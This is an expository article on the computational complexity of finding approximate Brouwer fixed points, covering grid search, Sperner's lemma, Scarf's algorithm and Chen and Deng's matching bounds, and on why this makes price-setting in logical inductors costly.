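# The computational hardness of approximate Brouwer fixed points and the cost of pricing in logical inductors

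## What is an approximate fixed point, and why does a logical inductor need one?

In the early twentieth century, L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous function from a convex, closed and bounded region of space into itself has at least one fixed point, which is a point that the function maps to itself. Economists use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that markets have equilibrium prices, and John Nash used it to show that every finite game has an equilibrium. The theorem establishes that a fixed point exists but gives no fast way to find one. Since the 1980s computer scientists have studied how long the search must take, and most of their results for functions of many variables suggest that it is slow.

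Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. The algorithm published with the theory treats these probabilities as prices in a market. Each day it must find prices at which no trader can gain more than a tiny amount, which is a fixed-point problem with one variable for each sentence on sale.

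### Brouwer's theorem on the cube

In work on computation, the region is usually the cube [0,1]^d, the set of all lists of d numbers between 0 and 1. If f is continuous and maps the cube into itself, then some point x* in the cube satisfies f(x*) = x*.

For d = 1, the proof needs only the intermediate value theorem, by which a continuous function on an interval takes every value between any two of its values. Let g(x) = f(x) − x. Since f(0) ≥ 0 and f(1) ≤ 1, we have g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. So g(x) = 0 for some x in the interval, and at that point f(x) = x. The graph of f starts on or above the diagonal y = x and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

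This proof also gives a search method, which starts by evaluating g at the midpoint of the interval. Whatever the sign of g there, in one of the two halves g is at least 0 at the left end and at most 0 at the right end, so that half contains a fixed point. Ten evaluations narrow the search to an interval about a thousandth wide. The method fails in two or more dimensions because f(x) − x is then a vector, and knowing that vector at one point is not enough to determine which part of the cube to discard.

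### Small residual and short distance

A computer that works with fractions usually cannot represent a fixed point exactly. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − x² maps [0,1] into itself, and its only fixed point there is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, which is irrational. An algorithm therefore has to return an approximate fixed point. This can mean either a point close to a true fixed point or a point that f moves only slightly, and the two are easy to confuse.

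*On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) distinguishes weak from strong ε-fixed points. A weak ε-fixed point of a function f is a point x whose residual |f(x) − x| is at most ε, where the bars denote the largest difference in any coordinate. A strong ε-fixed point is a point within ε of some exact fixed point x*. Logical induction needs only the weak kind, for reasons explained in the discussion of the market below, so "approximate fixed point" without qualification means a weak one.

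An approximate fixed point can be far from every exact one. For example, let f(x) = min(1, x + 0.01) on [0,1]. The only exact fixed point is 1, but the residual |f(x) − x| is at most 0.01 everywhere, so every point is an approximate fixed point at ε = 0.01. This includes 0, which is at distance 1 from the exact fixed point.

In the other direction the implication holds, at a price that depends on how steep f is. A function has Lipschitz constant L if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y, so that moving the input by some amount moves the output by at most L times as much. For a point x near an exact fixed point x*, the triangle inequality gives

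|f(x) − x| ≤ |f(x) − f(x*)| + |x* − x| ≤ (L + 1)|x − x*|.

A point within ε/(L + 1) of an exact fixed point therefore has a residual of at most ε. Conversely, if L is below 1, the function shrinks all distances, so it has exactly one fixed point, and any point with a residual of at most ε lies within ε/(1 − L) of it. The example above has L = 1, so this second bound doesn't apply to it.

For any single function, a small enough residual guarantees that x is near some exact fixed point, but the residual may have to be extremely small. *The Computational Complexity of Games, Equilibria, and Fixed Points*, by Etessami, describes four-player games whose descriptions have length proportional to n. For some constant c > 0, the players in these games can have strategies where no one can gain more than 1/2^(2^(cn)) by switching, yet some probability in those strategies differs by 1 from its value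 in every exact equilibrium. Writing down that tolerance takes a number of bits exponential in n. Etessami observes that a small residual is arguably sufficient for many purposes in economics, but useless for problems such as finding the value of a stochastic game, where the fixed point itself is the quantity of interest.

### What an algorithm may know about the function

Continuity alone does not guarantee that an algorithm can find even an approximate fixed point by evaluating the function. Suppose an algorithm picks points in [0,1] by some fixed rule, and every evaluation returns 1 below 1/2 and 0 at or above 1/2. After finitely many evaluations, it outputs a point y. Consider the evaluated points together with y. Let a function equal 1 up to the last of these points below 1/2, equal 0 from the first at or above 1/2, and fall in a straight line between them. This function is continuous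 and agrees with every evaluation, but its residual at y is at least 1/2. More evaluations can narrow the gap and make the line steeper, but they do not lower this bound.

A known Lipschitz constant prevents this. A function with constant L can fall from 1 to 0 only over an interval at least 1/L wide, so the gap cannot keep shrinking. A finite grid then suffices in any dimension. If the grid is fine enough that some grid point lies within ε/(L + 1) of the exact fixed point, that grid point has residual at most ε by the inequality above. Formal statements of the problem therefore include L among the inputs. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) takes ε, a constant L > 1, d and f as inputs and defines the task as finding a point of [0,1]^d with residual at most ε. The paper also analyzes how many more evaluations an algorithm needs if it must choose its evaluation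 points in batches, seeing the results only after each batch. On a line, k batches require on the order of (1/ε)^(1/k) evaluations, so a single batch does no better than a grid.

A Lipschitz constant does not help in the same way with the strong notion. Etessami and Yannakakis note that for Lipschitz functions in general, no finite number of evaluations guarantees a point near an exact fixed point, whereas finitely many, though exponentially many, guarantee a small residual. But on a line, the halving search closes in on an exact fixed point of any continuous function, however steep, though it cannot guarantee a small residual without a Lipschitz constant.

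All of these arguments use the black-box model, in which an algorithm can learn about f only by choosing points x one at a time and receiving f(x). The model counts these evaluations and ignores any computation between them. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) uses this model. Its appeal is that it allows unconditional lower bounds, proved by the kind of argument just given. If two functions agree at every evaluated point and have no approximate fixed point in common, the algorithm must be wrong about at least one of them.

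In the white-box model, the algorithm has the formula or circuit that computes f, and we measure the algorithm's running time. A market that knows its traders' formulas is in this position. Having the formula can make a fixed point much easier to find. For 1 − x², for example, an algorithm can solve a quadratic equation without ever evaluating the function. The hard functions in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) are white-box, because each is given by two circuits that compute its value at any point in polynomial time. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) obtains the black-box version of such a problem by replacing the circuits with an oracle, which returns values without revealing how it computed them. A lower bound on evaluations does not apply to an algorithm that can inspect the circuits. In the white-box model, the evidence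 of hardness comes from a class of search problems called PPAD.

### Probabilities as prices

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logic. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as it does from any statement, and a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfectly coherent reasoner must then be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before computing any digits of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets out to describe a reasoner who can reasonably assign φ a probability of about 10% until the digit is computed.

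A logical inductor uses a market in which every sentence of a formal language has a price between 0 and 1 each day, and that price is the inductor's probability for the sentence. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the posted prices, and the inductor has to take the other side of every trade.

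Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share daily. Once the deductive process has published the theorem, each new share is certain to earn a profit of 50 cents, so the trader's possible losses stop growing while its profits grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call this exploitation. In general, they value a trader's holdings each day under every assignment of true and false that the theorems published so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values, over time, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits, where polynomial-time means that the trader's computing time on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

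This condition is strong. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, then for large enough n a logical inductor assigns high probability by day n to the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on the nth input. This holds even if running the program on that input would take vastly longer. Otherwise, a trader who had spotted the pattern could make a steady profit.

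To make prices safe, the market has to take into account what traders will do at those prices. What they do depends on the prices. This is the circularity at the centre of the construction, and the way into it is that a trader does not hand over a fixed order such as "buy three shares of φ". It hands over a rule that turns prices into orders, and the market studies the rule before it posts anything. Write g(p) for the demand at prices p: the number of shares of each sentence that the trader buys, with sales counted as negative. A natural way to correct prices is to raise whatever the trader would buy and lower whatever it would sell, which gives the map

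f(p) = p + g(p), with each coordinate cut off at 0 and 1.

At a fixed point of f, the trader leaves each sentence alone, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, and none of these can make money. So any fixed point of f gives prices that solve the trading problem, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists as long as g is continuous.

The market can also use a price with a small residual. Suppose a trader buys a hundredth of a share at every price. This gives the map from the earlier example, min(1, p + 0.01), whose only exactly stable price is $1. At a price of 0, this trader can gain at most one cent, so if a one-cent loss is acceptable, the price need not be near the exact fixed point. If a trader instead buys 1 − p − p² shares, then f(p) = 1 − p² and the stable price is irrational. At a price of 0.618, the trader buys fewer than 0.0001 shares and can gain less than a hundredth of a cent.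 Logical inductors post rational prices, so they cannot rule out a small loss to this trader.

Knowing that fixed-point prices exist is not enough to find them. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who compares the price of φ with the price of its double negation, "not not φ", buys the cheaper one in proportion to the difference, and sells the same amount of the more expensive one. If the prices are 0.2 and 0.8, the trader buys 0.6 shares of φ and sells 0.6 shares of "not not φ", and the map f returns 0.8 and 0.2. Applying f again returns 0.2 and 0.8, so a market that kept correcting its prices this way would alternate between the two pairs forever, even though every pair of equal prices is a fixed point.

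### A sentence about its own price

The circularity is hardest to handle for a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Formal arithmetic can express such sentences with the technique Gödel used to build a sentence about its own unprovability.

Any price for a share of χ is wrong by at least 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true, so the share pays $1 and a buyer gains more than 50 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false, so the share pays nothing and a seller gains at least 50 cents.

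Suppose a trader acts on this abruptly, buying one share whenever the price is below 0.5 and selling one share otherwise. Its demand is +1 below the threshold and −1 at or above it, so it is never 0. The price-correcting map sends every price below 0.5 to 1 and every other price to 0, so its graph jumps over the diagonal and the map has no fixed point. It has no approximate fixed point either, since the residual is at least 1/2 at every price. With a new sentence of this type each day, the trader would make at least 50 cents a day for as long as the market stayed open.

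Garrabrant and colleagues rule this trader out by requiring that demand be a continuous function of prices. A continuous version might buy one share below 49 cents, sell one above 51, and in between trade (0.5 − p)/0.01 shares, where p is the price in dollars, so that it buys half a share at 49.5 cents. Its demand falls continuously from 1 to −1 and is zero at 50 cents, so the market posts that price and the trader does nothing. The same reasoning covers any continuous trader that trades shares of only one sentence. If it buys at some price and sells at another, then by the intermediate value theorem there is a price in between at which it does not trade. If it buys at every price, the market can post $1, and the trader cannot profit because a share never pays more than that. If it sells at every price, the market can post $0, and the trader cannot profit because it receives nothing for its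 shares.

At 50 cents χ is false, so a share is overpriced by 50 cents. A trader could sell at exactly that price, but continuity would force it to keep selling a little just below 50 cents, where χ is true and selling loses money. The market would then settle at a slightly lower price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity requirement as a limit on how precisely a trader can see prices, so a small enough change in price barely affects its behaviour. They prove that over a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices converge to the threshold. If the threshold is 80 cents instead, the price settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

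Continuity guarantees that a stable price exists, and the Lipschitz constant determines how finely the market must search for it. The trader above changes its order by two shares over a two-cent range, and its map has Lipschitz constant 99. If the range narrows to a hundredth of a cent on either side of the threshold, the constant rises to 9,999. A trader's order can change arbitrarily steeply with price as long as it stays continuous, so the market has to handle maps of any steepness.

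Pricing a single sentence takes little computation even against the steeper trader. Each halving of the interval doubles the precision, so the steeper trader requires only about seven more evaluations than the gentler one. But a logical inductor has to price more and more sentences as the days pass, and the demand for each can depend on the prices of all the others. For the black-box model, the abstract of *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points* reports that any algorithm based on function evaluation takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025) gives a recent version of the result, in which the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of variables even when the accuracy and the Lipschitz constant stay fixed. A market that can read its traders' formulas might do better. Garrabrant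 and colleagues describe their own algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", but there could be a more efficient one, or a way for a reasoner to resist exploitation without computing fixed points at all.

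## How do algorithms find approximate fixed points?

One obvious way to look for stable prices is to start anywhere, apply the correction f(p) = p + g(p), and repeat until the prices stop moving. This fails against the trader who compared φ with "not not φ", because the market swaps the prices 0.2 and 0.8 forever. If the market makes only half of each correction, it goes straight from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.5, where that trader does nothing, but half-corrections fail against other traders.

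### A trader that drives prices away from the fixed point

Suppose the market sells two sentences at prices p1 and p2, and a trader's demand for them is

g1 = −(p2 − 1/2), g2 = p1 − 1/2.

The trader sells the first sentence when the second is expensive, and buys the second when the first is expensive. The only fixed point is (1/2, 1/2).

Start the market at (0.6, 0.5), which is 0.1 from the fixed point. The next five corrections give these prices:

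| Correction | p1 | p2 | Distance from (1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.57 |

If u = p1 − 1/2 and v = p2 − 1/2, a correction turns (u, v) into (u − v, u + v). Since (u − v)² + (u + v)² = 2(u² + v²), each correction multiplies the straight-line distance from the fixed point by √2. It also rotates the prices by 45 degrees around that point. The sixth correction would make p2 negative, so the cut-off puts the prices at (0.5, 0). After that they circle the edge of the square forever, visiting each corner and the middle of each side once every eight corrections.

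Smaller corrections slow this outward movement but don't stop it. If the market makes only a fraction h of each correction, the distance from the fixed point grows by a factor of √(1 + h²) per step, which is above 1 for every h > 0. With h = 0.1, it grows by about half a percent per step.

Repeated correction works when f has a Lipschitz constant below 1, because each step then shrinks the distance to the fixed point by at least that factor. But traders' demands need not give such an f. A market with access to this trader's formulas could set both to zero and solve the two linear equations, but this works only because the demand is linear. A general method cannot assume linear demand or a Lipschitz constant below 1.

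### Searching a grid

The simplest method that always works is to evaluate f at every point of a fine grid and return the point with the smallest residual. The faster the displacement f(x) − x can change, the finer the grid must be. Let M be a Lipschitz constant for the displacement, again measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. For the price-correcting map, the displacement is the trader's demand, except where the cut-off applies, so M can be the larger of 1 and the demand's Lipschitz constant.

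A grid search divides each side of the cube into k equal parts, which gives k^d small cubes, and evaluates f at the centre of each. Some small cube contains an exact fixed point, and its centre is within 1/(2k) of that point in every coordinate, so the residual at the centre is at most M/(2k). Taking k = M/(2ε), rounded up, makes this at most ε. The number of evaluations is then about (M/(2ε))^d, which for fixed d grows like (M/ε)^d.

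For the trader above, M = 1, so an accuracy of ε = 0.01 needs 50 points along each side, or 2,500 in all, which is trivial for a computer. With ten sentences and the same M, the count is 50^10, or about 10^17. At a billion evaluations a second, the search takes about three years. Improving the accuracy to 0.001 multiplies the count by 10^10, and the search takes about 31 billion years.

### Sperner's lemma and a walk through triangles

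Grid search uses only the size of each displacement. Emanuel Sperner's 1928 lemma about coloured triangulations provides a way to use the displacement's direction as well.

Take a square grid with spacing h on [0,1]² and give each grid point one of three colours, written here as letters:

- L if f moves the point left, or if the point is on the right edge of the square;
- D if the point is not L, and f moves it down or it is on the top edge;
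- N (for "neither") otherwise.

The function cannot move a point on the right edge further right, or a point on the top edge further up. So the horizontal displacement is at most 0 at every L point, the vertical displacement is at most 0 at every D point, and both are at least 0 at every N point.

We cut each small square into two triangles along the diagonal from its lower left to its upper right corner. Suppose some triangle has all three colours. The horizontal displacement is at least 0 at its N corner and at most 0 at its L corner. These corners are at most h apart in each coordinate, so the displacement changes by at most Mh between them and lies between 0 and Mh at the N corner. Comparing the N corner with the D corner gives the same bound for the vertical displacement. The residual at the N corner is therefore at most Mh, so that corner is an approximate fixed point if h is at most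 ε/M.

For the two-sentence trader and a grid with spacing 1/3, the colours are as follows, with p1 increasing to the right and p2 increasing upwards:

| | p1 = 0 | p1 = 1/3 | p1 = 2/3 | p1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p2 = 1** | D | L | L | L |
| **p2 = 2/3** | D | L | L | L |
| **p2 = 1/3** | D | D | N | L |
| **p2 = 0** | N | N | N | L |

An algorithm can find a three-coloured triangle without checking all of them by treating each triangle as a room, and each side with one N end and one L end as a door. It walks from room to room through the doors. When it enters a room, it checks the corner opposite the door it came through. If that corner is D, the room has all three colours and the search is over. If it is N or L, the room has exactly one other door, and the algorithm leaves through it.

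The walk has to start from outside the square, and only the bottom edge has doors to the outside, because the left edge has no L points, the right edge has only L points, and the top edge has no N points. The bottom edge has only N and L points, starting with N at the left corner and ending with L at the right, so the colour changes an odd number of times along it.

In the table there is one such change, between (2/3, 0) and (1, 0). Entering there, the walk passes through five rooms:

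1. (2/3, 0) N, (1, 0) L, (1, 1/3) L. The other door is the diagonal.
2. (2/3, 0) N, (1, 1/3) L, (2/3, 1/3) N. The other door is the top side.
3. (2/3, 1/3) N, (1, 1/3) L, (1, 2/3) L. The other door is the diagonal.
4. (2/3, 1/3) N, (1, 2/3) L, (2/3, 2/3) L. The other door is the left side.
5. (2/3, 1/3) N, (2/3, 2/3) L, (1/3, 1/3) D. This room has all three colours.

At the N corner of the last room, (2/3, 1/3), the trader buys 1/6 of a share of each sentence. The residual is 1/6, within the guaranteed bound of Mh = 1/3.

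The walk can never loop, because returning to an earlier room would require a third door into it. On other grids, the walk might leave the square through a different door on the bottom edge. Each such walk uses two outside doors, and the number of outside doors is odd, so at least one leads to a three-coloured room. This argument proves Sperner's lemma for the square and also gives an algorithm for finding such a room.

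On a grid with 101 squares along each side, the same trader produces a walk that goes up the right edge to about halfway, then left to the centre. It passes through 201 of the 20,402 triangles and ends at a point with residual below 0.01. A function with more complicated directions can make the walk wind through a large share of the triangles.

### Scarf's algorithm

In the 1960s, the economist Herbert Scarf turned this kind of argument into a practical method. His 1966 paper, *The Approximation of Fixed Points of a Continuous Mapping*, addressed general continuous functions, and he went on to compute equilibrium prices for model economies. Engles, in *Equilibrium under Deformation of the Economy*, traces the guarantee that the algorithm stops to Lemke and Howson's earlier principle that a path cannot return to a room with only two doors. Lemke and Howson had devised a path-following algorithm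 for two-player games.

In d dimensions, simplices replace the triangles. A simplex is the region spanned by d + 1 corners, such as a tetrahedron when d = 3. There are d + 1 colours, and a door is a face whose d corners have the first d colours, one each. If a simplex has a door, its remaining corner either has the missing colour or repeats one of the first d. If it repeats a colour, the simplex has exactly one other door, in which the remaining corner replaces the corner of the same colour. Each step of the walk replaces one corner of the simplex, so it needs at most one new evaluation of f, and the algorithm stores only the current simplex.

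Etessami presents the method for functions on the set of points whose coordinates are non-negative and sum to 1. This set suits an economy where only relative prices matter. The method gives each grid point z a colour i for which z_i is positive and f does not increase the ith coordinate. Such an i always exists, because if f increased every positive coordinate, the coordinates of f(z) would sum to more than 1.

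The simplices are small enough if no coordinate of x or f(x) changes by more than ε/(2n) within any one of them, where n is the number of coordinates. In a simplex with all n colours, each coordinate has a corner where f does not increase it, so f increases that coordinate by at most ε/n anywhere in the simplex. Since the coordinates still sum to 1, any decrease in one is balanced by increases in the other n − 1, so the decrease is less than ε. Every point of the simplex is therefore an approximate fixed point.

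Scarf's original version used a dense finite set of points instead of a triangulation. Ivanov (2019) compares it with the usual proof from Sperner's lemma and notes that this choice forced Scarf to reverse the inequalities in the colouring rule. Scarf also followed a path, whereas the usual proof only checks whether a count is odd or even. In place of simplices he used "primitive sets", which are groups of points picked out by their positions relative to the rest of the set. According to *Matching Algorithmic Bounds for Finding a Brouwer Fixed Point* (Chen and Deng, 2008), Harold Kuhn replaced primitive sets with simplices in 1968, and most later general-purpose algorithms followed him.

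The abstract of *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points* attributes to Scarf the hypothesis that the algorithm's typical running time is polynomial in the number of variables. For this to hold, a typical walk must visit only a tiny fraction of the simplices, because the standard triangulation of a d-dimensional cube divides each grid cell into d! simplices, giving d!·k^d in total when there are k cells along each side.

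Later experiments on a related algorithm support this hope. The algorithm in *A Complementary Pivot Algorithm for Market Equilibrium under Separable, Piecewise-Linear Concave Utilities* (Garg, Mehta and colleagues, 2015) also follows a path to an equilibrium, in markets where a buyer's benefit from each good is made up of straight-line segments. On randomly generated markets, the number of steps grew only linearly with the total number of segments, even though the problem is among the hardest in PPAD. This is encouraging for economists who want to solve a particular model, but it is weaker evidence about logical inductors, because their traders' combined demand need not resemble that of a random market.

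Engles describes another weakness of Scarf's method. After finding an approximate solution, it could not use that solution's location to search for a more accurate one, because a three-coloured triangle on a coarse grid need not contain any three-coloured triangle of a finer grid. For the function min(1, x + 0.01), a search with ε = 0.01 may stop at 0, but at any smaller ε the approximate fixed points are all close to 1.

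In the early 1970s, Curtis Eaves found a way to improve a rough solution without starting again. He added a dimension to the problem and used it to stack finer and finer approximations of f on top of one another. A single walk moves through these layers towards better solutions, but it can also turn back into coarser layers, and it may still be long.

### Testing the boundary and cutting the cube

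The halving search for a single sentence uses the signs at the two ends of the interval. In higher dimensions, a search can use the colours on the boundary in the same way.

In any rectangle made up of grid squares, each three-coloured triangle has one N–L door, and every other triangle has none or two. Adding up the doors of all the triangles counts each door inside the rectangle twice and each door on its boundary once. So if the number of doors on the boundary is odd, the rectangle contains a three-coloured triangle.

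The algorithm then cuts the rectangle in two along a grid line. Doors on the cut lie on the boundaries of both parts, so they are counted twice and the combined count stays odd. One part therefore has an odd number of boundary doors, and the algorithm can discard the other. It needs to evaluate f only along the cut to decide which part to keep.

In the table of colours above, the whole square has one boundary door. A cut along p1 = 2/3 contains another door, between heights 1/3 and 2/3. The strip to the right of the cut has two boundary doors and the region to the left has one, so the search keeps the left region. Three more cuts, along p1 = 1/3, p2 = 1/3 and p2 = 2/3, leave only the central square, where the earlier walk ended.

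Chen and Deng explain that an algorithm of this kind was already known in two dimensions. It uses the winding number, which is the number of full turns the displacement arrow makes as its base goes once around a region's boundary. For the two-sentence trader, the arrow makes one full turn along any small circle around (1/2, 1/2). A nonzero winding number guarantees a fixed point inside the region, and when the region is cut, at least one part also has a nonzero winding number. In higher dimensions, it was harder to find a test that carries over from a region to one of its parts.

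The solution is a parity test that works in any dimension. It uses a grid with spacing at most ε/M and labels a point 0 if its residual is at most ε. Otherwise, the label gives the last coordinate that f moves by more than ε and whether that move is positive or negative. The displacement changes by at most ε between neighbouring grid points, so neighbours never have opposite labels.

In the plane, call an edge of a grid square bad if one end has the label for right and the other has the label for up. Suppose no corner of a square is labelled 0. Opposite labels cannot occur in the same square, so its corners have at most two different labels. If those are right and up, the label changes an even number of times around the square, and each change is a bad edge. Otherwise, the square has no bad edges. A square without a 0 label therefore has an even number of bad edges. If a larger region has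 an odd number of bad edges on its boundary, it must contain a point labelled 0, which is an approximate fixed point.

For higher dimensions, Chen and Deng define bad faces one dimension at a time. A point is bad if its label is the positive first direction. A face of dimension t is bad if its corners are labelled with exactly the first t + 1 positive directions and an odd number of its (t − 1)-dimensional faces are bad. They prove that a d-dimensional grid cube without a 0 label has an even number of bad faces. The rest of the argument is the same as in the plane. To start the search, they surround the grid with an extra layer of points whose labels point inwards, which gives the outer boundary exactly one bad face.

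With n grid points along each side, a cut contains about n^(d−1) points. Cutting once in each of the d directions halves every side and takes fewer than 3n^(d−1) evaluations in total. The next round works on a cube with sides half as long, so it costs at most about half as much, and the one after that half as much again. All the rounds together therefore take at most 6n^(d−1) evaluations. After allowing for the extra layer and for rounding, Chen and Deng prove an upper bound of

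8⌈M/ε⌉^(d−1)

evaluations, where the brackets mean rounding up. The bound holds for d ≥ 2 when M/ε is above 192d³ and 1/ε is above 4d. For fixed d, the cost of finding an approximate fixed point thus grows like (M/ε)^(d−1), one power less than for grid search. The computation between evaluations adds a factor that depends only on d.

The following table compares the two methods for M = 1 and an accuracy of one millionth:

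| Number of sentences | Grid search | Chen and Deng's upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^6 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10^56 | 8 × 10^54 |

With two sentences and a billion evaluations a second, the method cuts the search from several minutes to less than a hundredth of a second. With ten sentences, it is about a hundred times faster than grid search, but both take far too long to be practical. The boundary test reduces the gain because it needs a grid twice as fine in every direction. Chen and Deng also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to a constant factor for each fixed d, so no algorithm that only evaluates the function can reduce the number of evaluations by another power of M/ε.

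## Why must every algorithm that only evaluates the function take exponentially long?

With one sentence on sale, the halving search needs three or four more evaluations for each additional decimal digit of accuracy. With two sentences, each additional digit multiplies the total number of evaluations in Chen and Deng's method by about ten. In *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fix points* (1989), Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved that no deterministic algorithm in the black-box model can avoid this kind of growth.

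As before, M is a Lipschitz constant for the displacement and ε is the largest acceptable residual, both measured by the largest coordinate. In two dimensions, the number of evaluations must grow at least in proportion to M/ε. For a fixed dimension d above 2, the 1989 bound is proportional to (M/ε)^(d−2), according to Chen and Deng. An accuracy of D decimal digits means ε = 10^(−D), so the bound becomes (10^D·M)^(d−2), with both D and d in the exponent. This agrees with the abstract of the 1987 conference version by Hirsch and Vavasis, *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points*, which describes the worst case as exponential in both the number of digits and the number of variables.

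### A path hidden in the cube

The proof needs a large family of functions that look alike at almost every point but have their fixed points in different places. Aviad Rubinstein describes and adapts the idea in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*. The cube is divided into subcubes, and each function has a path that runs from centre to centre, always moving to a neighbouring subcube. On the path, the displacement f(x) − x points along the path. Away from the path, it points in the same default direction everywhere. Since the path is thin, almost every evaluation gives the default direction, and the algorithm learns only that the path does not pass there.

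The default direction is upwards, so a point away from the path rises until it reaches the top of the cube. The map cannot move points out of the cube, so upward arrows would have to shrink to nothing at the top face, and every point there would be fixed. To prevent this, the arrows near the top turn sideways and lead to the path's entrance, which lies on the top face. From the entrance, the path drops to a lower level, winds through that level and stops. Every arrow has at least a certain length except near the end of the path, so the fixed point that Brouwer's theorem guarantees must lie there.

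### Blending the arrows

The function has to be continuous, so the arrows must change gradually from the path's direction to the default direction. If two opposite arrows met in the middle of such a change, they would cancel and create a fixed point that has nothing to do with the path's end. Rubinstein's construction avoids this by turning the arrow in stages. The following table shows the arrows around a stretch of path that runs to the right, where h is a small distance and the default direction is up:

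| Position | Arrow |
|---|---|
| 3h or more above the path | up |
| 2h above | left |
| h above | down |
| on the path | right |
| h below | up |
| 2h below | left |
| 3h or more below | up |

At distance h the arrow points towards the path, and at distance 2h it points opposite to the path's direction. At distances in between, the function blends the arrows from the two nearest rows in proportion to distance. Arrows in neighbouring rows are perpendicular. If each has length δ, their blend is shortest at the midpoint, where its length is δ/√2, or about 0.71δ. Without the leftward arrows, the function would blend downward arrows directly with upward ones above the path, and the displacement would be zero halfway between them.

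Each arrow changes to the next over a distance h, so the displacement changes at a rate of about δ/h. Choosing δ much smaller than h keeps the Lipschitz constant bounded.

Where the path turns a corner, the function cuts the corner with a straight segment from a point shortly before it to a point shortly after it. Along this segment, the arrow changes from the old direction to the new one. These two directions are also perpendicular, so they do not cancel. The corner itself gets the default arrow. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* uses the related fact that, in the 1989 functions, wherever several subcubes meet at an edge or a corner, the displacement is nearly the same in all of them. A circuit that approximates the function therefore does not have to determine which subcube such a point belongs to.

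### An adversary who chooses the path late

An algorithm could follow the path from its entrance, but the path can be extremely long. It could also evaluate points elsewhere to look for a later part of the path. To show that no mixture of these strategies is fast, Chen and Deng turn the search into a game on a grid with m points along each of its d dimensions.

Bob, who stands for the algorithm, names a grid point. Alice tells him whether the path goes through it and, if it does, shows him the path from its start to one step past that point. Bob wins if he names the end of the path. Alice can choose the path as she goes, as long as some path fits all her answers so far.

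This is a valid proof of a lower bound because Bob follows a fixed rule. If Alice had chosen her final path at the start and answered honestly, Bob would have asked the same questions and heard the same answers, so his rule fails for that path.

In two dimensions, a path in this game goes through the rows in order, moving left or right within each row before stepping to the next. In three dimensions, a path goes through the layers in order and follows a two-dimensional path of this kind in each layer.

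Suppose Bob tries to trap the path by asking about every point of a wall across the grid. If Alice says no to all of them, the path must end on the near side, and Bob can ignore the rest. But the wall contains m^(d−1) points, and until he has asked about all of them, Alice may be able to take the path through a gap. Each point she rules out makes at most 256^(d−1)·m grid points unsafe for her to continue from. The grid has m^d points, so safe ones remain for about (m/256)^(d−1) questions. Chen and Deng prove that if m is a multiple of 256 and at least 12d, then after this many questions at least m^d/8 grid points could still be the end of the path. Whichever point Bob picks, Alice can therefore reveal a path that ends somewhere else.

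Chen and Deng turn a path into a function by using a grid four times as fine, which leaves room for the arrows around the path. Bob can work out the arrow at any point of this finer grid by asking Alice at most two questions. So if an algorithm could find the fixed point with fewer than half of (m/256)^(d−1) evaluations, Bob could use it to win.

This function is defined only on grid points, where each arrow points along one of the axes. Chen and Deng extend it to each small cube of the grid by taking a weighted average of the arrows at the cube's 2^d corners. No small cube has opposite arrows at two of its corners. If none of its corners is a fixed point, the arrows use at most d directions, so at every point of the small cube one direction has at least 1/d of the weight and nothing cancels it. The average is then at least 1/d times as long as the arrows at the corners. Those arrows have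 length M/(2d), measured in grid steps, to keep the function within its Lipschitz constant. The two factors of 1/d put a factor of d² into the final bound.

### Matching bounds in fixed dimension

The resulting theorem in Chen and Deng gives a lower bound of

(1/4)·⌊M/(8192·d²·ε)⌋^(d−1) − 1

evaluations, where the brackets mean rounding down. It holds under the same conditions as their upper bound of 8⌈M/ε⌉^(d−1), and for fixed d the two grow at the same rate. This answered a question that Hirsch and colleagues had left open about fifteen years before.

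Their two-dimensional bound was already tight, but its proof did not extend directly to higher dimensions. For d = 3, each extra decimal digit of precision multiplies the older lower bound by 10 and the older upper bound by 1,000. It multiplies both of Chen and Deng's bounds by 100. Part of the improvement in the lower bound can be explained geometrically. If a path stays within one level of the cube, an algorithm can cut that level with walls of about (M/ε)^(d−2) points and count how often the path crosses each wall. The paths in Alice and Bob's game use all d dimensions, so a wall that cuts them needs about (M/ε)^(d−1) points.

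The following table gives Chen and Deng's bounds for three sentences and M = 1:

| Accuracy ε | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−6) | 42 | 8 × 10^12 |
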